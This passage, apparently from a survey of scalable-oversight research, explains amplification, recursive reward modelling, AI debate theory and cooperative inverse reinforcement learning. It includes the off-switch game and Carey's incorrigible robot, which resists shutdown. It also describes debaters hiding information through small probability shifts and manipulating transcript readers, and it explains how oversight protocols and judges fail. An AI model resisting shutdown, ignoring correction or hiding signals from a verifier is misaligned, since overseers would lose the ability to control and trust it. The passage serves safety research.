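In amplification, H's values enter through how H splits questions and recombines the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, H might ask about usefulness, cost and possible risks. To combine the answers, H has to decide how much a shorter wait is worth in construction costs, or how heavily to count an expense due in thirty years. H doesn't have to state these values, because X learns them by learning to predict the combined answers.

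In recursive reward modelling, the user conveys their values by reading the assistants' reports and deciding which design is better, and the reward model learns to predict that decision. The user can optionally comment on how an agent reached its result, but may not be able to if the agent's workings are hard to interpret. As the agents take on more of the evaluation, the user's judgments become fewer and more general. In amplification, H's part can shrink too, since a sophisticated enough X could propose the subquestions itself.

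The reward model in recursive reward modelling therefore describes what a person approves of, while H' in amplification describes, at least in outline, how a person thinks through a problem. Garrabrant and Shah agreed that feedback on reasoning carries more information about people than feedback on results. If so, it is harder to avoid human models in amplification with a human expert than in recursive reward modelling.

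### A program as expert or evaluator

The four processes of amplification don't require H to be human. H has to produce subquestions, read the answers and give a final answer. H' can imitate a program as easily as a person, and if the program needs very little compute, H' is unnecessary. X learns from questions and answers regardless of who or what produced them.

The goal changes to whatever the program's rules compute. Suppose the programmer forgets the extra application for odd numbers. To apply σ nine times to 1, the program queries the result of four applications, then of four more, and returns 5 instead of the correct answer, 3. X will learn to answer 5, and nothing in the training will correct it, because the program is the only standard of correctness. A person who made the same slip might notice that eight and nine applications gave the same result.

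Developers could catch the error with a separate check on the answers, but then they might not need the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues say that with an external measure of quality, an AI could search for whatever method scored best. Their scheme closely resembles Expert Iteration, the approach behind the game-playing program AlphaZero. In Expert Iteration, a search procedure improves on a network's moves, and the network learns to imitate the search. The main difference is that Expert Iteration has an external objective, such as winning the game.

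A program can be useful as H if it can split a problem correctly, even if solving all the resulting pieces would take it too long. Another of the paper's tasks is to add up a function over all the strings of 0s and 1s that match a pattern with some digits left blank. The program fills in the first blank with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results. This rule is exact, but each blank doubles the work, so 40 blanks would take about a trillion lookups. Amplification gives X a chance to learn a shortcut, if a learnable one exists.

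Few questions outside mathematics and computing can be split into smaller questions by an exact rule. Leike and colleagues give the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask for Denmark's population, how many pineapples the average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. A program could multiply the answers together, but choosing those three questions takes some knowledge of the world.

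A language model has that knowledge, and *J-Zero* (2026) uses one for both of H's jobs. The model follows one prompt to break a task into three to five simpler subtasks, ordered so that the early ones help with the later ones, and another to combine the solutions, resolve contradictions and fix obvious mistakes. This replaces the person, but H's standards still come from people, as an AI judge's do. The prompt also adds its designers' preference for answers that are not unnecessarily verbose.

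A program can take the human's place in recursive reward modelling if it can act as the test φ. Suppose A₂ writes a sorting program and A₁ looks for a list on which it fails. Nobody can test every possible list, but a fixed checker can quickly test the sorting program on any one list. A₁ earns a reward for finding a failure, and A₂ earns one if A₁ finds none. This setup doesn't need the assumption that a system can learn the user's intentions, because the checker defines the goal exactly. It still relies on the assumption that evaluation is easier than production, which seems to hold here.

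However, the checker must test for the right goal. If it checks only that the output is in ascending order, A₂ can win every time with a program that returns an empty list. A more capable A₁ would not help, because its objections count only when the output fails the same check. A person would see immediately that the items were missing. Even with a perfect checker, A₂ earns full reward for a faulty program whenever A₁ fails to find a list that the program sorts incorrectly.

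## Debate: the game, its theorems and what they assume about the judge

Debate is meant for questions where an objection may itself need defending. The two sides keep answering each other until the point in dispute is small enough for the judge to check. By contrast, when one AI writes a sorting program and another looks for a list that breaks it, a fixed checker can decide who is right, because each objection is a single list.

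### The rules of the game

Irving and colleagues define the game as follows:

1. Two agents, Alice and Bob, see a question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each agent tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

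Once training is over, developers can stop at the second step and use the answers without holding a debate.

In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side resigns because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end when the judge feels sure, because this judge could have felt sure after every turn and would have been wrong at least once. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii halfway through. Even if Hawaii is the best choice, she loses for not having said it at the start, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

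A full case for an answer would cover the whole tree of arguments, replies and replies to replies. A debate follows a single path through that tree, and strong debaters choose a path that leads to the losing side's weakest point. The judge therefore has to accept that one exposed falsehood is enough to decide the debate. Irving and colleagues suspect that people will find this unnatural. In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving points unanswered, and a judge who has seen Alice expose one of Bob's claims as misleading may still believe a more moving one.

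The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, Irving and colleagues hope that honesty is the best strategy for both players at every Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. They regard the claim about lying as empirical, and it could be true for some questions and judges and false for others. They also have a theorem about what debate could achieve with ideal players.

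### The PSPACE theorem

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. The theorem involves three classes of yes-or-no problems:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- **NP** contains the problems for which every correct "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, however hard the proof is to find.
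- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one of them.

Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, H. Alone, H can solve problems in P. If one AI proposes a solution and H checks it, the pair can solve problems in NP. They prove that debate reaches PSPACE, meaning that for every problem in that class, there is a polynomial-time judge H such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many turns gives the right answer.

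Their proof is two lines long, because it relies on a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can take the form

there is an x₀ such that, for every x₁, there is an x₂ such that … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

where q is the question. Alice chooses the values after "there is" and Bob chooses those after "for every". The statement is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does.

A more direct argument uses a trick that Irving and colleagues describe for checking simulations. Suppose a computation needs m bits to record its full state, including its place in the program. It has at most 2ᵐ possible states and never repeats one, because it would then loop forever, so it finishes within 2ᵐ steps. Alice claims that it ends in "yes" and states its memory contents halfway through. If her claim about the end is false, then either the first half doesn't lead to her midpoint or the second half doesn't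 lead from there to "yes". Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after about m rounds, a single step remains for H to check. If Alice is honest, she can always give true midpoints, so Bob has no false half to pick. If she is lying, Bob can pick a false half every time, and the last step will be wrong. The debate has about m rounds with messages of about m bits, so its length is polynomial.

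In the proof of debate's main theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem therefore already fit the suggestion that Kumar and Garrabrant published a year later. Irving and colleagues draw confidence that debate can reach superhuman performance from AlphaZero's strength at Go, where the rules determine the winner.

But H exists only because the problem already has an exact definition, which a question like "Which transit design is best?" lacks. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies, and they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

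### Counting the primes up to 16

A debate over a count of primes shows how little the judge has to do. Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, but there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Because 16 is not prime, the debate can cover the sixteen numbers from 0 to 15. At each turn Alice has to say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and her two counts must add up to the total she has already claimed.

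| Range | True count | Alice's claim | Lower half | Upper half | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4, true | 3, but the true count is 2 | 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1, true | 2, but the true count is 1 | 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1, true | 1, but the true count is 0 | 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 0, true | 1, but the true count is 0 | 15 |

After Bob's fourth choice, Alice is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her count for at least one half would still have been false. If she had said six, she could have given a true count every time, and Bob would have had no winning reply.

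Each doubling of the range adds only one choice. For the numbers below 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), Bob chooses forty times, and the judge does some subtraction and tests one number. A short program can do all of this, probably with fewer mistakes than a person.

The debate must be long enough, though. If it stopped after three choices, the judge would know only that Alice claims 14 or 15 is prime. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study an unbiased judge with limited patience. The judge knows how likely every possible state of the world is and updates correctly on new evidence, but each debater can reveal only N facts. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the debate finds the truth, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. Beyond that limit, it can fail badly. For example, the question might be whether an odd number of eleven switches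 are on, when each is equally likely to be on or off. If each debater can reveal ten facts, and one reveals ten switches while the other reveals only irrelevant facts, the judge still gives each answer a 50% chance.

### Debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. For the primes below 2²⁰⁰, an honest Alice would need around 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite, which is more than any computer could carry out.

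*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) therefore limits the debaters to time P_time and the verifier to time V_time. The verifier may also ask q questions of an oracle, which stands for human judgment. A debate is doubly efficient if P_time is polynomial, V_time grows at most linearly with the lengths of the input and the questions, and q grows more slowly than the input, ideally not at all. The honest debater must be able to win within its time limit, even against a dishonest debater with no limit.

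The task is a set of written instructions that asks for a human judgment at certain steps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a version of the protocol that uses probabilities, because people don't always give the same answer. One debater, Alice, goes through the task step by step and reports the probability that each step comes out as 1. The debaters then draw a random number together to fix the outcome. The other debater, Bob, can stop at any step and dispute Alice's probability. The verifier checks that probability by asking the oracle the same question many times, and awards the debate accordingly.

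The number of human answers needed depends on K, which measures how strongly small changes in the oracle's answers can affect the final result, but not on the length of the task. The formula is 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150 × K rounded up. With K = 1, that comes to more than 19 million answers to a single question. A better proof could presumably reduce this number. The kind of judge matters because a deterministic program always gives the same answer, so the verifier would have to ask it only once.

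A more basic problem arises when Alice's argument doesn't come with a list of steps that she can carry out. Suppose she breaks a claim into a hundred sub-claims and exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob has the computing power to find out which. Bob may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to identify the false sub-claim. If he picks one at random, he finds it 1% of the time. With three levels of splitting, he succeeds once in a million attempts. Beth Barnes described this problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. The central claim about lying fails here because it takes less work for Alice to produce a bad argument than for Bob to refute it.

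*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) has Bob estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true instead of finding the false one. In the example, he could say 99% for all hundred. Alice can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, since she can't tell the false sub-claim from the true ones either. But if each sub-claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, there is only a 37% chance that all hundred are true, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion.

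An honest Alice with a hundred true sub-claims that nobody can check would do no better. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when their parts contain small errors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes two other weaknesses. First, the guarantee applies on average over many questions, so some individual answers can still be wrong. Second, Bob has a winning reply to each dishonest strategy, but that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways, which could make it hard to learn.

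### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how many bits of the input and the transcript a judge must look at. They call the smallest sufficient number a problem's debate query complexity. The debaters are again all-powerful, and the judge follows fixed rules without error.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Take a problem that a circuit of s logic gates can solve, each gate with two inputs. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then Alice's value for that gate and its two inputs. The total is

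log₂ s + 3

For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge therefore needs to read only 23 bits, although Alice's side of the transcript is about a million bits long.

The same technique works on the judge. In the debate from the PSPACE theorem, the judge runs in polynomial time, so Alice can write out the judge's whole computation, Bob can point to an error in it, and a second judge can check only that place. Because the first judge's circuit has polynomial size, the second judge reads a number of bits that grows like log n, where n is the input's length. In the other direction, the decision of a judge who reads ℓ bits can depend on at most 2^ℓ different positions. When ℓ grows like log n, 2^ℓ is polynomial, so the debaters can skip every round the judge would never look at, leaving an ordinary debate of polynomial length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the problems a judge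 can decide by reading on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a polynomial amount of extra advice for each input length. Letting the judge use randomness doesn't let it decide more problems.

The paper rightly presents this as good news for people whose time is expensive, but a short reading leaves little room for mistakes. If a judge misreads each bit 1% of the time, there is a 21% chance of at least one mistake in 23 bits, and a single mistake can send the judge to the wrong gate. A person could guard against this by reading everything twice. A program wouldn't need to, and it could also read the other million bits with very little computation, so the saving matters much less when the judge is a program.

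### Arguments that don't depend on any one claim

Li and colleagues returned to limited debaters in October 2026 with a protocol that covers the same stable arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob then either picks one of them for the next round or shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them, in which case she loses.

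In their example, an AI has done some social science research, and a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the correct papers in the field support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice claims that 66 support the assumption. If it is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of catching her by picking one at random. If she claims that only 50 papers support it, one false claim is enough to overturn the result, and his chance could be as low as one in fifty. Under the new rules, Bob can win just by pointing out how fragile her majority is.

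The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, ρ. A set of sub-claims is critical if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Each critical set is given a weight, and ρ is the largest possible total weight when the sets containing any one sub-claim weigh at most 1 in total. For 66 papers out of 99, ρ is 66/17, or a little under 4, and for 50 out of 99 it is 50. If Bob picks sub-claims with the frequencies given by the dual of this optimisation problem, he catches a lie at that level with probability at least 1/ρ.

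Over d levels, his chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is one in 64, so running about 290 debates would catch a false claim 99% of the time. The full tree of sub-claims has 99³, or nearly a million, endpoints. The guarantee holds for each question, and following the protocol honestly is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that provides answers to questions and no other information.

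A mathematical proof is the worst case for this protocol. One false step invalidates it, so for a proof with 99 steps ρ is 99, and Bob gains nothing over trying the steps one by one. That hardly matters if the proof is written in a form that a proof checker can read, because the checker will try every step. The limit on black boxes also doesn't obviously apply to programs. Nobody can read a person's source code, but debaters who have a test suite's source code can study it to see what the suite will reject.

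### Learning from verdicts alone

All of these results describe what good debaters would do, but not how they would become good. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats debate as a learning problem. In each round the debaters get a new question, the proposer predicts an answer, both sides argue, and the judge rules on whether the arguments prove the prediction. The debaters know only that their judge belongs to some set of possible judges. They never see the correct answer, so after a "no" they can't be sure whether the prediction was wrong or they argued for it badly.

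Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposing debaters can never learn the task, while cooperating debaters learn it after a fixed number of mistakes. This doesn't show that cooperation is safer, because cooperating debaters in this model share the goal of being right. Debate uses opponents because nobody could count on debaters to share that goal.

The result about misjudged rounds is more worrying. For any number d, there are tasks that the best learner masters with d mistakes when every verdict is right, but on which every learner makes on the order of d × k mistakes when k verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, k wrong labels cause about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. With d = 20, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could therefore leave the debaters wrong about 20% of the time, while wrong labels at the same rate would lead to an error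 rate of about 1%. These are worst cases, and wrong verdicts may do less damage in real tasks. The proof doesn't depend on what causes the wrong verdicts, so a buggy program acting as judge could do as much damage as a tired person.

### Judges who are wrong in the same way each time

Most of the theory does not allow for a mistaken judge. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that doubly-efficient debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. If everyone is sure that Bali is in Thailand, the theorem counts that as the correct answer. If a test suite replaced the person, its results would define correctness in the same way.

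Irving and colleagues worried from the start about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept and the judge doesn't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved the verdicts of 369 people by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Debate can still help people, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that it helped human judges more than weaker AI judges.

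One response is to design debates whose results hold despite some bad judgments. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post by Irving, models the person as a function H from questions to probability distributions over answers, and the debate's overall procedure as a program M that consults H. M(H) must be safe. M can ask again if H's errors are random, but this doesn't help if H is wrong in the same way each time, and M must still reach a safe result. The papers in Li and colleagues' example show how that could work. A majority of 66 out of 99 holds even if sixteen are consistently misjudged, but one misjudgment can overturn a majority of 50.

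This requires an estimate of how often people are wrong. In a comment, Wei Dai asked Irving how anyone could set that rate, since many important questions have no ground truth to compare people's answers with. The objection is strong because experimenters can measure how often people misjudge questions with known answers, but debate is most needed for questions without them, and people may be worse at those.

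Zhang and colleagues account for the person's mistakes in their theorems, which cover a setting with one AI and no opponent. The person makes a series of small checks, rejecting the claim at the first failure and accepting it once enough checks have passed. Suppose a false claim passes each check at most half the time and a true one passes 95% of the time, with both rates including the person's mistakes. Five checks let through at most about 3% of false claims and accept 77% of true ones. Ten checks let through at most 0.1% of false claims but accept only 60% of true ones, so more checking is not always better. The theorem also needs the two rates as inputs, which raises Wei Dai's question again.

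Another old idea is to use more judges and take a majority vote, as Irving and colleagues suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes when this should work. The original theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in the eighteenth century, assumes that the judges vote independently and that each is right more than half the time. A majority of eleven such judges who are each right 70% of the time is right 92% of the time. If each judge is usually wrong, a majority does worse than a single judge. The same is true of voting among a language model's samples.

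Shared biases cause this reversal. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time on nine questions in ten, but only 30% of the time on the tenth because of a common prejudice. One judge gets 75% right overall. A very large jury gets 90% right, but is wrong about the tenth question almost every time. A debater in training would therefore have an incentive to look for arguments that turn other questions into ones like the tenth.

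Juries of AI models can also contain a broken judge. *RoPoLL*, a theoretical and experimental paper, shows that a single corrupted judge can bias ordinary polling without limit. For example, the scores 6, 7, 7, 8 and 1,000 have an average of about 206, though their median is still 7. The paper's more robust averaging method tolerates corruption in up to half the jury, but it can't help if most of the judges share the same mistake.

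Debate designers might be able to map a judge's mistakes in advance. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes treating each sub-claim in a debate as a small trial, and measuring how well the judge tells true sub-claims from false ones and how well the judge's confidence matches the results. Designers could then keep debates from depending on the kinds of sub-claim the judge often gets wrong, although to measure this they would again need sub-claims they already knew to be true or false.

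Even a judge who always reaches the right verdict can come away with the wrong impression. There are usually many honest ways to win, which differ in which true facts they mention and how they frame them, and Holland and colleagues point out that a debater can choose among them for its own reasons. They analyse this problem in the probabilistic protocol of doubly-efficient debate. The verifier has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, so she can shift all of them slightly upwards or downwards to convey something unrelated to the question. The information conveyed in each round grows with the square of the shift, and the total grows with the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Bob also checks a moving window of recent rounds for errors that keep going in the same direction. This limits the strategy they studied, but it gives the verifier more work and may not stop other strategies.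 Even when the judge is a program, with no impressions to manipulate, a debater can still manipulate the people who later read the transcript.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour, if three requirements were met. Developers would need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees about exploration, meaning assurance that training tries enough strategies to find the good ones.

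People who have thought about this for years disagree about whether anyone can meet such conditions. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI (gustaf 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

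## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: its theorems and the human they assume

Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all rely on a person's answers or verdicts, and they work poorly when those are bad. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person can do a task while a robot watches, infers what they want and helps. The robot can still make mistakes, because it relies on a theory of how people's actions follow from their goals, and that theory may be wrong.

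### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. If a driver always slows down near schools, for example, a reward function that penalises speed near schools explains this better than one that counts only journey time.

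To make the inference, the robot needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how actions depend on the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common ones. The simplest is that people act optimally. Another is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to

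e^(β × Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if they take action a now and act optimally afterwards, and β measures how rational they are. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action. With two actions and β = 1, Boltzmann rationality gives the same formula that reward models use to predict which of two summaries a person will prefer. The last model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random.

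Even with the right behavioural model, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward doesn't change which action is best. But a person who always walks to work might enjoy the walk or might be saving the bus fare, and the difference matters if a robot is about to book them a taxi.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two problems with having a robot infer a person's reward function and then act on it. The first is that the robot might adopt the reward function as its own. If it learns from someone's mornings that they want coffee, its goal should be for that person to have coffee, not to get coffee for itself. This problem is easy to fix. The harder one is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as though the robot weren't there. Making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach someone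 to make it. A good teacher would also show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons on the coffee machine do.

### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a game between two players on the same side, a robot and "a human or principal". Later papers also call it an assistance game. Its formal definition is a list of components:

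M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- **S** is the set of possible states of the world.
- **A^H** and **A^R** are the actions available to the human and the robot.
- **T** gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions.
- **Θ** is the set of possible goals, and θ is the actual one.
- **R(s, a^H, a^R; θ)** is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- **P₀** gives the probabilities of the starting states and goals, and both players know it.
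- **γ** is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Only the human observes θ at the start. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Because they share the reward, both gain when the human teaches and the robot learns, even though neither behaviour is programmed in.

Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve, and general methods can take doubly exponential time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this game reduces to a problem with one decision-maker, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both players can see, but not θ. It tells the robot what to do and gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each possible goal, such as "make paperclips if you prefer them and staples if you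 don't". These rules are enough because θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot doesn't. Each hidden state of the POMDP pairs a state of the world with a goal, so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states.

The reduction also shows that the robot doesn't need to remember the full history. In at least one optimal pair of strategies, the robot uses only the current state and its belief about θ (the probability it assigns to each possible value), while the human uses these and θ itself. Future rewards depend on the state, θ and the players' later actions, so if two histories lead to the same state and the same belief, the best way to continue is the same.

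This pair of strategies is the best the players could do if they agreed on a plan before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

### Paperclips and staples

The worked example has two turns. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

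Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04, because one of each would be worth only 1. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1. On its last turn, its best option is to act on the average of its belief, 0.75. At that value, 90 paperclips are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so it makes 90 paperclips. At the true θ, the 92 paperclips they make between them are worth 47.84.

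If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each. She gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but the total rises to 51.

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total reward | Total at θ = 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 47.84 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 44.16 |

The thresholds follow from the third column. Making two paperclips is better than making one of each when 92θ > 51, or θ > 51/92 ≈ 0.554. Making two staples is better when 92(1 − θ) > 51, or θ < 41/92 ≈ 0.446. Between these values she should make one of each, whereas a human acting alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. The robot's replies are still best when she uses these thresholds, so neither player has a reason to change.

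Averaged over all values of θ, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3. The example matters because it proves that acting like an expert isn't always the best response to a robot that expects an expert. Designers who assume that people will act as though they were alone should expect experienced users to act differently.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used the cooperative framework to find out when a robot would leave the switch alone. Their robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

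The robot's incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of its better alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. As a hypothetical example, suppose the robot thinks its action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 8, because she stops the action whenever it would do harm. The incentive to wait is therefore 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human the incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

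The result depends on a connection between the human's decision and U. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would never be better than following the robot's own best guess. In the example, if she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot defers if she is wrong less than a third of the time. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e. It then defers only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time, and if it were certain of U, it would have no reason to defer to anyone who might be wrong.

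A constant error rate is crude. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume instead that the human is noisily rational, so that she makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they find that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope π′(U) measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow an action as it gets better. P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her decision, which is higher when the robot is less certain and when she is better at telling good actions from bad. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it equally often but at random.

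"The Off-Switch Game" gives an example where deference would be wrong: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler has little idea, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants, but in the paper's calculations this made the robot less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, since a robot with no idea what people want can't pick a sensible action to propose.

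The game also leaves out other sources of information about U. A robot that had them might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumptions of a normal distribution and noisy rationality. It shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, whatever the robot believes and however the human is irrational. But the robot still needs accurate values for them.

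### A robot that is sure of the wrong thing

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game in which a programming error removes the robot's incentive to defer. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a flipped sign in its code and values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. This robot rates the risky action above the safe one for both values of θ, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games, the robot has this error and θ is 1, which results in a loss of 50. Averaged over all games, these losses come to 2.5 points per game. The human can't gain enough in the other games to offset them, so none of her strategies has a positive expected result.

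An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because a faulty robot has no incentive to obey. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot ignores her. The reward is then 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. Hard-coding fails if the robot can avoid the states in which the switch works. Carey also tried compensating the robot for shutting down with the reward it would otherwise have expected. Whether that worked depended on whether avoiding the switch carried a trivial penalty or a trivial benefit.

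These cases don't contradict the off-switch theorems, which assume that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. Carey's robot is uncertain about θ but not about the formula that contains it. To be sure of deferring, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which Carey considers computationally intractable. The flipped sign is a realistic error, since the same kind of mistake made GPT-2's training go wrong at OpenAI two years later.

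### Behaviour can't reveal how rational someone is

The robot's model of the human can also make it confident of something false. Suppose A is one point better for someone than B, but they pick B every day out of habit. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a choice of B is about 2.7 times as likely if B is better by a point than if A is. The model treats each choice as independent evidence, so after ten days the odds in favour of B are about 22,000 to 1. A robot this confident would have almost no reason to listen if the person later objected.

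*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a robot can't learn both what people want and how irrational they are from their behaviour alone. The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The robot sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

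Someone who drinks tea every morning may like tea and be good at getting what she likes. She may also hate tea and reliably choose what she hates, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. All three explanations predict the same behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce this behaviour. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation has a version that fits whatever she does there. If a robot picks one of these reward functions and acts on it, the possible loss is at least half of the worst loss it could cause.

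Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help either. If an explanation's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, the fixed routine is among the simplest, since it needs only a description of the behaviour. The explanation in which she seeks out what she hates is about as complicated as the sensible one, because a program can turn either into the other by flipping two signs. Their argument requires a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as reasonable, but a language designed to favour the right answer would already contain that answer.

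People judge one another's rationality and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which aren't in the behaviour itself, and that designers have to build some of these in. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning builds in the assumption that the human is trying to maximise the reward. The theorem means that no amount of observation can check this assumption.

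### How accurate the model has to be

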